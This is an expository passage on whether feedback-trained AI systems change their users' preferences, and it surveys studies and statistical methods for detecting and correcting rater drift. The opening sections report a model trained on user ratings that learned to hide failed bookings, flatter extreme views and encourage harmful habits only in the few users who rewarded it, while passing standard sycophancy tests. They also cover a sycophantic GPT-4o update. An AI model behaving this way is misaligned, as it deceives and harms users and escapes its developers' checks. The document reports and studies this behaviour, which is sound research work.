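Language models let researchers test whether such incentives actually change how a learner behaves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the model and gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of what earned approval, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every conversation.

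| Type of conversation | What the model learned | How it raised its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | To encourage harmful habits the user wanted to keep | Pleased users as they were |
| Political questions | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view | Pleased users as they were |
| Booking a ticket | To hide that the booking had failed | Misled users about quality |
| Advice on a risky choice | To leave out the risks, so that undecided users went ahead | Misled users, and changed what they chose to do |

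The last case comes closest to an induced preference, but the users lacked information when they decided, so their choices don't show that they wanted anything new. Williams and colleagues also made these users enjoy the risky choice and so rate the rest of the conversation higher, a setup they concede is unrealistic.

In a follow-up experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave it to them, while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked average behaviour would probably have missed this, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

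Adding ordinary safety data during training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the test scores. Another safeguard, which used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking. This would be an attempt to change what users want, at least for that trip, and it arose because the safeguard had blocked an easier way to win approval.

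None of this required long-term planning, as the researchers trained over only one or two turns. Longer horizons of up to ten turns did not make the harm significantly worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore supports the argument about ratings given afterwards, but does not test the theorem about long horizons.

The result also doesn't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone, since the reward explains the behaviour with or without intent. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications don't settle whether it intended to manipulate.

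The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues decided what those users would reward, so the results show what training can do with exploitable feedback but not how common such feedback is. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. Those annotators misjudged the quality of the answers, which could happen without any change in their idea of a good answer.

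### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

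The episode is good evidence that a model can pass its user tests by satisfying preferences people already have. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. It also does not show that the model induced new preferences, since users may have liked agreement just as much before the update.

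Controlled studies support that reading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of one model. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one.

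People who chose the more agreeable version were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. So most of them were probably not mistaking agreement for expertise. They chose after three exchanges with each version, which leaves little time for their preferences to change. A developer who trained on these choices would get a more agreeable model without changing anyone's preferences.

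### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

To find out whether an assistant changes what people want, researchers need to assign people to different assistants and follow them for longer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them.

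The table shows the average score for the warm versions minus the average for the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | 11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | 0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, whole month | 6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, end of the month | 5.8 |

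The warm versions became less engaging over time, while the cold versions became more engaging. Yet people who had used the warm versions had a stronger wish for AI companionship at the end of the month, after adjusting for their answers at the start. The 95% interval for that difference is 3.2 to 8.5 points.

This is the best evidence here for an induced preference in the strict sense. The question was about future companionship in general, not the chatbot people had been using, and people were assigned to versions at random, so those who already wanted companionship couldn't have picked the warm ones. People rated the versions almost equally helpful, so the warm ones don't seem to have misled people into thinking they were more useful.

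People may instead have learned what a warm chatbot is like, without their tastes changing. Part of the difference could also come from the cold versions putting people off. In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and a month later the warm versions had made no significant difference to their wish for companionship. Either the effect requires repeated conversations or it fades within a month. The four-week study can't distinguish these, because its last measurement came at the end of the conversations, not after a period without them.

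Attachment is harder to interpret because, although sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions, most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. When offered a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 44% of people took it. Perceived understanding fell over the month, and four weeks with a warm version did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

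Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at leaving it rose or fell. They describe the 23.0% who liked it less but felt sadder as showing signs of dependency. That is lower than the 28% or so expected if the two changes were unrelated, since sadness rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

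### Agreement and other people

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. People who used the agreeable version had a weaker preference for seeking advice from friends and family over the chatbot than people who used the neutral version, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

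Each person rated their own chatbot, so the difference between the groups may not reflect a change in what people want. The agreeable chatbot was more pleasant to talk to, and people would rate a more pleasant adviser higher even if their preferences hadn't changed. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which fits this explanation better than a taste that grew with use. Offering both groups the same two chatbots at the end would have been a better test of whether preferences had changed.

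The finding about satisfaction with other people is more suggestive. The agreeable group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although the two groups spent similar amounts of time with others. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the agreeable group had worse friends to begin with. In a separate experiment, people who had one conversation with the agreeable version expected it to take more effort to feel understood by a friend, relative or partner.

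Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless agreement raises the standard by which people judge one another. That would be a change in the acceptance threshold, like the one that may have made Chatbot Arena's voters harsher. People could want the same things from a friend as before but be harder to satisfy. The effect is small, the measure was exploratory, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade.

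Other trials show how easily heavy use can look like the cause of attachment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day became more emotionally dependent on it, even when the analysis adjusted for their earlier dependence. But people chose how long to talk, so loneliness or a bad month could have increased both their use and their dependence.

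Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random. For a given amount of use, people whose chatbot had an emotionally expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed. But people with the expressive voice also talked for longer, and adjusting for time removes any dependence that the voice caused by keeping them talking, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group's withdrawal-related dependence rose by about 18%, while the other group had a similar rise in a different measure, a sense of failing to cut down. The second group's rise is a reason not to attribute the whole of the first group's rise to its way of using the chatbot.

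### Whether training would favour the change

Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. kept their models fixed while people used them. Their trials can show that an assistant affects people, but an influence incentive exists only if those people also give higher scores.

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on what the developer rewards. If the reward is how engaging people find a chatbot, warmth has an 11-point advantage when training uses first conversations, but only a 4-point advantage when it uses twentieth conversations. As with clickbait, a longer horizon would account for some of the appeal wearing off. If the reward is how often people come back, a longer horizon might favour warmth more, because people who want more AI companionship may return even as they enjoy each conversation less. The trial required everyone to talk every weekday, so it couldn't measure how often they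 would have returned by choice.

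## How to tell whether the learner caused a change

Developers who suspect that a learner has changed its raters usually have a log of what the learner showed the raters and what the raters chose. The choices in such a log can reverse completely even though no rater has changed.

### A reversal without a change

Suppose a rater likes answers of five sentences best, and her utility for an answer of L sentences is

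u(L) = −(L − 5)²/4

An early policy offers her one answer of two sentences and one of three. Their utilities are −2.25 and −1, so under the Bradley–Terry model she picks the longer answer 78% of the time. Training on those choices lengthens the answers, and a later policy offers her one answer of seven sentences and one of eight. Their utilities are −1 and −2.25, so she now picks the shorter answer 78% of the time.

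If the developers fit a reward model that multiplies length by a single weight, the early choices give a weight of +1.25 per sentence and the late ones give −1.25, so the rater seems to have started to prefer shorter answers. Pooling equal numbers of early and late choices gives a weight of zero, as if she didn't care about length.

A model with a squared term, w₁L + w₂L², fits both sets of choices exactly when w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = −0.25. Apart from a constant, that is her true utility. But a rater whose preference changed from longer answers to shorter ones would have made the same choices. We can't tell from the log which of the two she is, and more choices between the same pairs in the same periods wouldn't help. Showing her the two- and three-sentence answers again in the later period would. She will pick the three-sentence answer 78% of the time if her taste hasn't changed, and 22% of the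 time if it has reversed.

### What a closed loop can identify

Waggoner's objection to the muscle-interface experiment, in which Madduri inferred how people adapted while the decoder was also changing, concerns a similar problem. The method divides the data into short windows and holds the decoder still within each one. For every window it finds the matrix E, the encoder, that best predicts the person's muscle activity u from the task variables x, such as the positions of the target and cursor. "Best" means the smallest value of

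Σ ‖u − Ex‖²

The analysis treats a change in E between windows as adaptation by the user. Waggoner argues that users who adapt in different ways can produce the same series of fitted encoders, so the series doesn't show how any one user adapted.

His proof compares a user who always responds with u = E*x and one who responds with u = (E* + Δ)x, where Δ varies over time. He chooses Δ so that its effects cancel within each window:

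Σ Δ x xᵀ = 0

The fit then gives E* for both users. Suppose there is one task variable, E* = 1, and a window contains inputs of 1 and 2. The unchanging user responds with 1 and 2, so the fitted encoder is 1. The other user responds with 1.4 and 1.8, and the fitted encoder is again (1 × 1.4 + 2 × 1.8)/(1² + 2²) = 1.

The theorem is correct, but its cancellation condition is hard to meet. If Δ is constant within a window, it comes outside the sum, and the condition becomes Δ × Σxxᵀ = 0. When the inputs vary in every direction, only Δ = 0 satisfies this. In the example, a user who responds 10% too strongly to both inputs gets a fitted encoder of 1.1, so the change is visible. A change stays hidden only if the user's behaviour varies within the window so that the differences cancel, or if it affects only their response to inputs that the window doesn't contain. People may well adapt within a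 window, but nothing would make their changes cancel in window after window.

The construction also shows only that a changing user can look constant. The opposite error, in which a constant user appears to change, is more worrying for Madduri's analysis. Waggoner says this can happen because a new decoder alters the user's inputs. But if a user always responds with E*x, the fitted encoder will be E* whatever the inputs are, as long as they vary enough. A constant user will appear to change only if the fitted model has the wrong form or the noise is related to the inputs.

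### Curved responses and lasting noise

Both problems are more likely in practice than a perfect cancellation. Suppose a user's muscle activity equals the cursor's error, up to a maximum of 2. Early on, errors of 1 and 4 produce activity of 1 and 2, and the best straight line through zero has a slope of 0.53. Once the decoder has improved, errors of 1 and 2 produce activity of 1 and 2, and the slope is 1. The user seems to have become almost twice as responsive but hasn't changed. The straight-line reward model was wrong about answer length in the same way.

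Noise causes trouble when it lasts long enough for the learner to react to it. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), when noise is large compared with the signal, the estimate of the controlled system approaches the negative inverse of the controller, so engineers trying to measure the system end up measuring their own controller.

Suppose the press officer's ratings don't depend on length, but drop for months at a time when she is busy. The assistant adds 20 words to its drafts for each point that last week's average rating was below her usual average. Long drafts will then coincide with busy weeks, so in a regression of her ratings on length, each extra word will appear to lower her rating by nearly a twentieth of a point. If the developers later change the rule to 10 words per point, this estimated effect will double, as if she had come to dislike length more, although only the assistant's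 rule has changed.

An accurate model of the noise can correct this. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods working directly from the loop's inputs and outputs may require such a model. But developers are unlikely to know how long a rater's busy periods last or how much they affect her ratings.

### Random probes

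Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder that don't depend on anything in the loop. The press officer's assistant could similarly choose the length of one draft in ten at random. These lengths wouldn't depend systematically on her workload, so her ratings of those drafts would show how length affects her ratings. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) demonstrates the same remedy on machines, where an independent excitation signal removes the bias in the direct estimate.

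*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* explains that probing with an outside signal gives the right answer in linear systems but only reduces the bias in nonlinear ones. Probes must also cover the right range. Varying the later answers by a sentence or so around seven and eight would not have exposed the false reversal, but offering answers of every length from two to eight sentences in both periods would have. Even a perfect set of probes shows only how a rater responds at each time, so finding out why the response changed takes a comparison that rules out some of the possible causes.

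### The same items, months apart

A frozen reference is an unchanged item or model that people rate repeatedly. If the press officer's developers save a pair of drafts in January and show her the same pair in June, better drafts can't explain a different answer. Other explanations are still possible, including a change in who is rating if the reference goes to many people. On Chatbot Arena, voters judged frozen models more harshly over time, but further comparisons within the same voters were needed to show that turnover didn't fully explain the change.

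The reference items should cover the range of outputs from both the early and the late learner. They should also be presented the same way each time, since a redesigned page or a stronger neighbouring draft can change how the rater judges an unchanged draft. Using both pairs and single drafts helps to distinguish a change in her threshold from a change in her ranking. If she rejects more single drafts but makes the same choices within pairs, her threshold has probably risen and her ranking has not changed.

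Raters will change some of their answers to repeated items through ordinary inconsistency. If a rater picks the short draft over the long one 70% of the time and answers independently on each occasion, two of her answers will differ 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 42% of the time, with 21% of repeats switching from short to long and 21% from long to short. If her chance of picking the short draft falls to 40% before the items are repeated, 42% of repeats will switch to the long draft and 12% to the short one. The difference between these two rates, 30 percentage points, equals the change in her preference. The total number of switches is a poor measure of it.

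For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. Because they were inconsistent about responses they had called only "slightly better", the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". That makes sense for testing a reward model, but it would make a change in raters harder to find, because choices between closely matched responses, though noisy, change the most when a preference shifts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the utility gap by 0.5 increases the chance that a rater chooses a response from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%.

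A limitation of this design is that raters who remember the drafts may repeat their old answers to stay consistent, which hides a real change. Longer gaps between ratings and unfamiliar pairs of similar quality reduce this risk, although new pairs reintroduce some uncertainty about whether the options are equivalent.

### New raters beside experienced ones

Another approach is to have newcomers and experienced raters rate the same items on the same day. Both groups have been exposed to the same news and releases of rival assistants, but only the experienced raters have spent months with this learner.

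*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used this comparison to study whether people learn to ignore ads on its search page. One fixed group of browsers received a new ad system for months. Each day, the researchers also gave that system to a fresh random sample from a large pool that normally received the old one. Both groups had the new system that day, so a difference in how readily their users clicked on ads came from what those users had seen before.

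In studies that typically lasted about three months, people's willingness to click changed with the quality of the ads and approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Partly because of such results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. People may have learned whether Google's ads were worth opening without any change in their tastes.

Random selection makes Google's comparison convincing. Without it, newcomers are people who chose to arrive later, and they may differ from the early raters in ways that affect their answers. Experienced raters are also the ones who stayed, and people who disliked the learner may have dropped out. Developers can deal with the first problem by recruiting everyone at once and admitting them to the system in random order, but they still have to track those who leave.

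Even then, the experienced group has had both more practice at rating and more time with the learner than the newcomers. To separate these effects, the developers would need people who had rated just as much but had used a different system.

### Freezing the recogniser

Freezing one side of the loop shows how much improvement the other side can produce by itself. The bots that copied people's YouTube viewing froze the user's side, since they had no tastes to change. Cheamanunkul and Freund (2014) froze the machine's side in *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System*, though only in a simulation.

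Fifteen people played a writing game on a touch screen for at least 20 sessions. In each session they wrote the 26 lowercase letters in a random order, as quickly as they could while keeping them recognisable. The recogniser updated its models of each person's letters after every three to five new examples. The researchers measured how much information got through per second, which combines speed and accuracy. They then replayed the recorded handwriting through the original recogniser to calculate how well it would have done if it had never adapted.

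Adaptation by the recogniser significantly raised the rate, and its contribution levelled off after about ten sessions. The rate also rose significantly between the first five sessions and the last five when the original recogniser read the letters, because people had become faster. The amount of information in each letter had not changed, so their handwriting had not become easier for that recogniser to read.

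The replay identifies the recogniser's contribution for that particular handwriting, but it can't show how people would have written with the frozen recogniser, because nobody used it. Cheamanunkul and Freund say that a control group would have been better, and treat their result as a lower bound on the improvement due to human learning. That seems plausible, since people have more reason to adapt when the recogniser doesn't. But the bound could fail, because an adaptive recogniser may accept hurried letters that a frozen one would reject, and people using the frozen one would then have had to slow down.

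### Shuffling early and late outputs

If ratings rise during training, either the learner has improved or the raters have become more generous. *DeepDrummer* (Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert et al., 2020) separated these explanations in an experiment with 25 people and a program that composes drum loops. Each person rated 80 loops as "like" or "dislike" while a neural network learned to predict their ratings and used its predictions to select new loops. The network then stopped learning, and the person rated 60 new loops, half from the untrained network and half from the final one, shuffled and unlabeled.

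Alain and colleagues had worried that even if a system learned nothing, the share of loops people liked might rise from 20% to 35% as they got used to the task. Shuffling loops from the untrained and final networks together removes that problem, because if people grow more generous, they do so toward both kinds of loop. This makes the design well suited to showing that a learner has improved. People liked 37% of the loops from the untrained network and about 54% of those from the final one.

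It is much weaker evidence about whether the raters changed. They judged all 60 loops at the end, with whatever taste they had by then. If ten minutes of listening had given them a taste for the network's style, that would also have favored the final network. A second group could have spent those ten minutes rating loops from the untrained network and then judged the same shuffled loops. If the first group liked the final network's loops more than the second group did, the training sessions had probably changed how people judged them. Each network was fitted to one person, so the groups would have to judge loops made for somebody else, or for carefully matched partners.

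### Random assignment to different learners

None of the designs so far estimates an induced difference by itself, because nobody can observe one press officer living through the same spring twice. But developers can randomly assign many users to two learners, then ask them all to rate the same items. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers comes from the learners or from chance.

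Having every group rate a common set of items matters as much as how raters are assigned to groups. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots lost some of their appeal, but each group rated only its own chatbot. The ratings therefore can't show whether the warm group had also come to judge a cold chatbot differently.

A comparison group also prevents developers from crediting a learner with changes that any learner would have produced. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model without personalisation, and others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey. Several changes over the week came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. Without the group that used the unpersonalised model, researchers could easily have mistaken these changes for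 effects of personalisation.

Researchers need to assign people at random between the conditions they want to compare. Kirk and colleagues also found that people were twice as likely to say goodbye to their chatbot after a month of conversations as after a single one. But they recruited separately for the month-long and single-conversation studies, from the same pool, and did not assign people between the two at random. The difference is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the comparison between warm and cold versions.

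Developers testing for co-adaptation need to keep the two groups' training data separate or freeze at least one of the learners, which ordinary product tests don't require. If ratings from both groups train one shared model, each group affects what the other sees, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

### Measuring again after a washout

Hohnhold and colleagues use a form of washout that they call a post-period, in which both groups receive the same ads after months of receiving different ones. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from their earlier experience. A similar period before the experiment shows whether the groups started out alike. The main drawback is that the result arrives only after the treatment has ended.

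Some changes disappear quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice about three dilemmas and complete a values questionnaire after each. Some discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending a decision. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations instead.

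Straight after the conversations, people gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than people who had only read did, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were close to zero. The conversations probably made some considerations more prominent for a short time. But thinking about a new dilemma may have moved people's attention elsewhere, so we can't tell how long the shift would have lasted without it.

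Other changes last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so in five-minute chats, and the shift lasted two weeks. A washout of a few minutes or a day would have been too short to distinguish that change from one that was about to fade.

A washout shows how long a change lasts but not what caused it. Suppose the press officer writes her own summaries from June to September and still prefers long ones. If she would have preferred short ones after the same months with a frozen assistant, her preference is induced and has lasted. But if she prefers long ones because of her new manager, she would still prefer them without the assistant. Only a comparison group that went through the same washout can distinguish the two cases.

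A change that fades may be only an after-effect, as in motor adaptation. The rater's taste for long drafts might have depended on having read one an hour earlier. Such a change can still harm training, because the answers she gave before it faded are already in the data. Fading also doesn't prove that the change was shallow, since a rival assistant that writes short drafts could have shifted her preference back during the washout.

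A single measurement can also mislead, because a recent change may hide an older one, as in the reaching experiment. Measuring the rater's answers several times after removing the learner would show whether they settle, keep drifting or return to an earlier pattern.

### Auditing the raters' state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes looking for changes in raters by examining the models they helped train. It hypothesizes that people who label distressing material under poor working conditions come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, and that training passes this preference on to the model. Such an effect would come from the work rather than the learner, so it would be a rival explanation for a change that developers might otherwise attribute to the learner.

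The audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and requests on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Software would measure features such as how soon a response affirms the user's feelings and how much it affirms them before giving practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, these features will be strongest in replies about distress and close to normal in replies to neutral questions.

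Nobody has yet reported results from the audit, and its design can't show that raters changed, because a company that deliberately trained its model to comfort people in distress would produce the same pattern. The pilot study is especially far from testing the hypothesis. It would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3, but GPT-4o rather than human annotators rated the newly generated comparisons used in its preference training. According to the proposal itself, the pilot would only validate the measuring instrument, and finding a cause requires data on raters or a controlled experiment.

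The hypothesis most directly predicts that a rater's preference for comforting responses grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records that companies keep private, such as rater identities, timestamps and the content of earlier tasks. A company could go further by randomly varying the order of distressing and neutral tasks and inserting the same reference pairs throughout. If preferences on those pairs changed only after the distressing tasks, that would support the hypothesis.

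The proposal is more useful on what happens when raters share conditions. If 20% of labels come from people whose chance of preferring a comforting response has risen by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under those conditions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal the error if they have all shifted together.

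### A worked comparison

Suppose the press officer's developers randomly assign users to two assistants in January. One keeps learning from its users' ratings, and the other is frozen. In January and again in June, all users choose between the same saved pairs of drafts. The table shows how often they pick the longer draft.

| Group | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning assistant | 46% | 55% | +9 points |
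| Frozen assistant | 48% | 52% | +4 points |
| Difference in changes | | | +5 points |

This is a difference-in-differences calculation. Subtracting each group's January figure from its June figure removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as the frozen group's slightly stronger initial preference for long drafts. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes whatever affected both equally, such as news about AI or practice at answering the questions. A developer who looked only at the first row would attribute 9 points to the learning assistant instead of the estimated 5.

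The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if they had used the same assistant. Random assignment makes this reasonable as long as people drop out of both groups at similar rates. The assumption is less safe when the groups start far apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, increasing the utility gap between two options by 1 can raise the probability of choosing one of them from 50% to 73%, but only from 90% to 96%. The comparison would then show a 17-point difference between groups whose utilities had changed equally.

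Microsoft uses the same subtraction to detect whether people's response to a new feature is changing. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on the MSN home page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which would normally count as a success. But the gain shrank rapidly from day to day, and the calculation confirmed that the decline was unlikely to be chance. The researchers stopped the experiment early. They think people had clicked expecting the old website and kept clicking in confusion until they learned the button had changed.

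The two companies disagree about how far to trust this method. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to adjust for changes in a feature's immediate effect, because seasons and other updates can alter that effect while people are learning. They prefer to compare the two groups while both receive the same treatment. Sadeghi and colleagues accept that such changes can bias their estimate, but consider large ones rare in controlled experiments. They also point out that Google's approach requires splitting users into many groups, which makes the estimates noisier. Using common items largely avoids the dispute, because both groups of users judge the same drafts in January and in June.

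The 5 points are the induced difference relative to a frozen assistant, for those drafts and those months. To test whether skill explains the difference, the developers could add questions about details that short drafts omit. Extra ratings that don't train the assistant would again help to test whether the raters are rating strategically.

### How many judgments it takes

A 5-point effect is hard to detect with yes-or-no answers. The design has four cells, one for each group in each month. When about half the answers are yes, each answer has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With m independent judgments per cell, the difference in differences has a variance of about 4 × 0.25/m = 1/m and a standard error of about 1/√m.

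Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors:

0.05 = 2.8/√m, so m = (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 3,100

The developers would therefore need about 3,100 judgments in each cell, or some 12,500 in all. To detect an effect of 2 points, they would need more than six times as many. With random assignment, they could skip the January round and compare only the June answers. They would then need about 1,600 judgments per group, which is a quarter of the total for both rounds. The January round is worth running when the same people answer both times, because their January answers help to predict their June ones. It also lets the developers check that the groups began alike.

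These figures treat every judgment as independent. Twenty judgments from one person carry less information than one each from twenty people, because someone who likes long drafts will tend to pick them every time. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same rater, and each rater gives k answers, the required number grows by the factor

1 + (k − 1)ρ

When each person gives 20 answers and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each cell then needs about 9,100 judgments from 455 people, if different people answer in January and June.

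Asking the same people both times removes the part of this correlation that comes from stable tastes, because each person's usual leaning cancels in the subtraction. About 2,800 judgments per cell would then be enough if everyone in a group changed by the same amount, but people change by different amounts. If those changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the developers need at least 63 people in each group, however many questions each person answers.

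Raters who work under the same conditions can also resemble one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among the annotators who train chatbots, so the figure is only illustrative. The possibility of such correlation is still a good reason to assign learners at random within each office. If one office used the learning assistant and another the frozen one, no number of judgments could separate the effect of the assistant from that of the office.

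## Correcting the training signal for induced preferences

Suppose the comparison with a frozen assistant holds up, and the developers of the press officer's learning assistant conclude that it moved its users 5 points towards long drafts. The ratings already collected contain that shift, and next month's will too. To correct for it, the developers can adjust the ratings, change what the assistant is trained to maximise, weight old and new ratings differently, or ask for ratings at a different moment.

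### Re-anchoring labels with frozen references

A frozen reference can help correct labels as well as reveal that they have drifted. If raters reject an unchanged item more often than they used to, developers can measure the shift and subtract it from the labels the same raters gave other items in the same month.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged Chatbot Arena models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how harsh voters were each month using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted those estimates from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one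 had a significant fall.

Subtracting percentage points can give impossible answers for items that people rarely reject. Between the two periods compared earlier, rejections of the fourteen long-running pairs rose by 7.8 points, from 15.5% to 23.3%. Taking 7.8 points off a pair that voters now reject 5% of the time would leave −2.8%. Working in log-odds, the scale that Bradley–Terry utilities use, avoids this:

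corrected log-odds = today's log-odds − rise in the references' log-odds

Subtracting log-odds is the same as dividing odds. The odds of rejecting a reference pair rose from 0.155/0.845 = 0.183 to 0.233/0.767 = 0.304, a factor of 1.66. Suppose voters today reject a new pair of models 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. Dividing by 1.66 gives odds of 0.151, so voters in the earlier period would have rejected the new pair 13% of the time, if their standard had shifted by the same amount for every pair. The same correction lowers the pair at 5% to about 3%.

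Assuming a shared shift is reasonable when raters have become stricter in general, but not when they have changed their minds about one feature. If raters have come to dislike bullet points and none of the references has any, the correction will miss the change. If all the references have bullet points, it will wrongly adjust the ratings of drafts without them. A shared shift also cancels out when a rater compares two drafts, so estimating it doesn't help correct pairwise choices. For those, developers would need reference pairs that differ in features such as length and formatting, and a separate correction for each feature.

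Re-anchoring removes every change in the raters, whatever caused it. In the developers' experiment, users of the learning assistant went from picking the longer draft 46% of the time to 55%. Anchoring to January would return the 55% to 46%, erasing even what those users learned from their jobs or from rival products. To remove only the part due to the assistant, the developers would also need the frozen group. The log-odds rose by 0.36 in the learning group and 0.16 in the frozen group. The developers would subtract the difference, 0.20, which would correct the 55% to 50%.

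Chen and colleagues warn against removing all drift. If people's needs have really risen, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that, so they recommend reporting one figure at a fixed standard and another at today's. They also suggest a stricter anchor than their frozen models, which still receive new prompts. Saving both the prompts and the answers would keep the task fixed too.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

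Re-anchoring repairs labels after raters have changed. In their work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues try to estimate how a new system would change its users before anyone releases it, and to train the system to change them less. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect records of what users saw and chose under earlier recommenders.
2. Train a model to predict each user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, and adjust the model until its predictions match the choices people made.
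3. Simulate the new recommender. It shows a list, the model predicts the user's preferences and choice, the choice joins the history, and the process repeats.
4. Simulate the "safe" courses that the user's preferences could have taken. These are the two baselines described earlier: the starting preferences, and the "natural" ones that would develop under random recommendations.
5. Measure the distance from each baseline, which is how much less engaging the chosen items would be under the safe preferences.
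6. Train the recommender in the simulation, with a penalty for both distances.

Let E be the engagement under the preferences that the recommender produces, E₀ the engagement from the same items under the starting preferences, and E₁ the engagement under the natural ones. Taking off a third of each gap gives

E − (E − E₀)/3 − (E − E₁)/3 = (E + E₀ + E₁)/3

so penalising the two distances equally can amount to maximising the sum of the three scores, which is what the researchers did. Suppose that long drafts would score 9 under the taste the press officer would acquire from them, but 2 under her January taste and 3 under the taste she would have developed anyway. Short drafts would score 6, 6 and 5. An assistant trained on engagement alone would write long drafts. With the penalty it would write short ones, because 17 is more than 14.

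The table shows the results for recommenders trained on long-term engagement. "True dynamics" means the recommender trained on the simulated users themselves, and "learned dynamics" means it trained on the model from step 2. The researchers then scored all four using the users' true preferences.

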